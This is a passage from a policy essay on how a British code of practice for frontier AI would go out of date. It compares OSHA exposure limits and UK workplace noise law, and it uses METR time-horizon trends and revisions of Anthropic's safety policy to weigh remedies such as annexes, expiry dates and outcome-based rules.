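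Any change then had to go through the full procedure. In *Chemical Management and Permissible Exposure Limits (PELs)* (2014), OSHA opened a discussion of how to manage the problem. According to a trade magazine report, ISHN's *OSHA* (2015), 95% of the agency's limits had not changed since 1971. The limits covered fewer than 500 of the tens of thousands of chemicals in use. The 95% figure is now 11 years old, but it is unlikely to have fallen far at such a pace.

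OSHA's head, David Michaels, called the exposure limits "dangerously out of date". In ISHN's *The truth that sickens and kills*, he said that workers had been falling ill at exposures below some of the limits, including during the clean-up after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. He also said that updating hundreds of limits would take substantial resources.

The limits lasted because adopting them was much easier than replacing them. British law does not have that imbalance, since HSE follows the same steps to approve a code and to revise it. An AI regulator could still create the imbalance in practice. If ministers wanted a code quickly after an incident, officials might approve developers' existing practices and plan to improve them later, when there would be less political pressure to do so.

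### How fast AI is changing

METR's time horizon is the most cited measure of the pace of AI. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that a model is expected to complete with a given reliability, usually 50%. The tasks are mostly in software. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

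If a regulator revised its code every two years and the time horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon would double nearly seven times between versions, an increase of about a hundredfold. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's newer tasks, so the same trend would take them to about 2,700 hours, well over a year of full-time work. HSE once needed five months to turn a draft into a final code, and the time horizon would grow more than two and a half times in that period.

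The doubling time looks fairly solid. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), a blogger writing as ErnestScribbler reran the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10%. Over two years, though, a 10% change either way would put the total increase anywhere from about 67-fold to 170-fold. The horizons were less reliable than the trend, because a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

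A hundredfold increase in time horizon also does not make models a hundred times more capable or dangerous. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Progress is also slower on work that needs judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff did not consider any of the evaluations useful. A regulator therefore cannot yet count on AI to write the next version of a code's tests.

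Safety measures become outdated at different rates. A deadline for reporting incidents works much the same regardless of how long a task the model can complete. A sandbox may work for years, then fail suddenly when a model becomes able to find the flaw in it. Tests of ability become outdated fastest. If a code required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 30 hours, the rule might cover only the most advanced models when the regulator approved it. Two years later it could cover cheap models that nobody considered dangerous, so an old code can be too strict as well as too lax.

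### One developer's changes

The nine versions of Anthropic's safety policy give some idea of what a code would have had to keep up with.

| Version | Added or changed | Dropped or relaxed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Controls for future models, and comprehensive tests every three months | |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Separate assessments of a model's abilities and of its safeguards | The three-month testing schedule |
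| 2.1, March 2025 | A threshold for helping moderately resourced states develop weapons; two thresholds for automated AI research instead of one | |
| 2.2, May 2025 | | Protection against some insiders, which the security standard no longer had to provide |
| 3.0, February 2026 | A safety roadmap, regular Risk Reports and outside review | The commitment to pause if safeguards were not ready |
| 3.1 to 3.4, April to July 2026 | New thresholds for automated research and for novel biological and chemical weapons | The previous thresholds |

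The policy's purpose changed along with its details. In May 2025 Anthropic described it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Nine months later, when it announced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) called it a "voluntary framework" for mitigating catastrophic risks. Changes continued, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists five sets of changes since the previous report that are relevant to its reports.

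If a British regulator had approved version 1.0 as a code in late 2023 and had not revised it, developers would still have a strong reason to test every three months, a schedule Anthropic found counterproductive. They would also have a strong reason to pause when their safeguards were not ready, and many people would like that rule back. A slow revision process obstructs changes that reflect what a company has learned as well as those that reflect pressure from its competitors.

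Methods can improve within months too. In February 2026 Anthropic relied partly on a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find ways round its safeguards. It aimed to build an internal method at least as good as all the participants combined by January 2027. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met this goal in October with an automated system. If the company's own assessment is right, a code that had named bug bounties in February would have needed revising within eight months. A developer could have used the automated system instead, but might have had to justify it under section 17.

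### Remedies for an ageing code

In a 2024 paper, Schuett and colleagues proposed making broad principles mandatory first and adding specific rules later. They reasoned that the risks of frontier AI are poorly understood and changing, that many safety practices are new, and that developers are best placed to improve them. Specific rules are easier to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage companies to tick boxes. They also recommended having regulators closely supervise how developers meet the principles, and urgently building up regulators' expertise.

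Under the 1974 model, this would mean passing the general duty first, issuing ordinary guidance under it, and approving each practice as a code once there was good evidence for it. The weakness of this approach is that it depends on a regulator able to question developers' choices, and Britain does not yet have one. Without such a regulator, broad principles would leave developers doing much what they do now.

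Drafters can also choose wording that stays useful as safety practices change. The noise code set a numerical limit, and the trial judge found that none of the employers had asked who was at risk in their factories and how great the risk was. Requiring them to ask this and record the answer would have been useful at any noise level. An AI code could likewise require developers to look for new threats, report bad results and obtain outside review, whichever tests were in use at the time. But a company can follow a process carefully and still make a bad decision, as Cordia did with its risk assessment for home carers.

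Provisions that specify an outcome can stay partly up to date without being revised. The EU Code's security rules, for instance, describe the attackers a developer has to withstand, so developers have to improve their defences as AI tools make those attackers more capable. This works less well for rules on models' dangerous abilities, because experts do not agree on how to measure whether a model is safe enough.

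The EU Code also requires testing that is at least "state of the art", which makes its two-year review cycle less of a problem than it looks, because developers are supposed to adopt better tests as they appear between reviews. But it is hard, especially for a criminal court, to decide when a new test has become the state of the art.

Parliament could force a decision by making each approval lapse after, say, a year unless the regulator renews it. But if the whole code lapsed, developers would escape the burden in section 17, so they would have a reason to delay the new version. It would be better if following an expired code no longer counted in a developer's favour but ignoring it still counted against them.

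An expiry date would probably not have helped Mrs Baker. Officials reconsidered the 90-decibel limit in 1975 and 1981 and kept it both times. A review does little if the reviewers just renew the old limit, so the regulator should have to publish its estimate of the harm that remains when everyone follows the code.

The fastest remedy is to put short-lived material in annexes that an AI law would let the regulator change after a few weeks' consultation. Annexes would save no time under section 16, because revising one takes the same consultation and consent as revising the rest of the code. The AI law would also have to shorten the time developers get to comply, because the two years that the judge allowed for handing out ear protectors would use up an entire revision cycle.

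| Provision | How quickly it would probably age | Where it could go |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Slowly | Regulations or the main code |
| Outside review and reporting of bad results | Slowly | Main code |
| Security against a specified kind of attacker | Moderately | Main code, with suggested methods in an annex |
| Particular tests for dangerous abilities | Quickly | Annex with an expiry date |
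| Numerical capability thresholds | Quickly | Annex with an expiry date |

If the annexes were revised every few months, developers could assign a team to respond to each draft, but campaign groups with one or two staff could hardly keep up. The regulator would therefore have to limit the annexes to technical detail and leave decisions about acceptable risk to the slower process.

### The cost of waiting

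If a regulator waits until it knows what works, each developer sets its own standards in the meantime. Anthropic's Dario Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the size of the risk depends on what safeguards developers put in place, how they test them, and whether they are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model when something looks wrong. Anthropic's own policy shows how much a developer's policy can change when nobody requires it to stay the same.

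The history of workplace noise regulation shows the risks of waiting to legislate, as well as the risks of codes. In 1963 a committee under Sir Alan Wilson told the government that noise was permanently damaging workers' hearing. The committee called for voluntary action but thought that too little was known to justify legislation. General regulations came more than 26 years later, and in the early 1980s many people were still working in noise above 90 decibels.

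Official guidance based on incomplete science did some good during that time, because it gave the courts a date from which employers were negligent if they did nothing. The Ministry of Labour published its first booklet on noise in 1963, with only a rough guide to dangerous levels. In *Thompson v Smiths Shiprepairers* (1984), a case about shipyard workers, the judge held that "there was no excuse for ignorance" after the booklet, and that employers who offered no ear protection were negligent from 1963 onwards.

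OSHA's approach also has merit, because even an outdated limit rules out the worst conditions, though it does not protect everyone. In the agency's early years, the full procedure produced only 13 rules, covering 26 substances. If OSHA had waited to check every figure in the 1968 list before adopting it, American workers would have had no federal limit for most of the chemicals on it.

The case for acting early is stronger for frontier AI than for workplace noise, because a late correction may not help. Noise damages hearing over many years, so a stricter limit in 1990 still protected younger workers. But a single AI-assisted biological attack could kill thousands of people before anyone revised the code.

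An early code could still do harm if it gave developers an excuse to ignore dangers that the general duty would otherwise make them address. That is a reason to be selective about what goes into the first version, but not to delay the duty. A regulator can require developers to report serious incidents and monitor the models they are training before it knows the best test for biological weapons risks.
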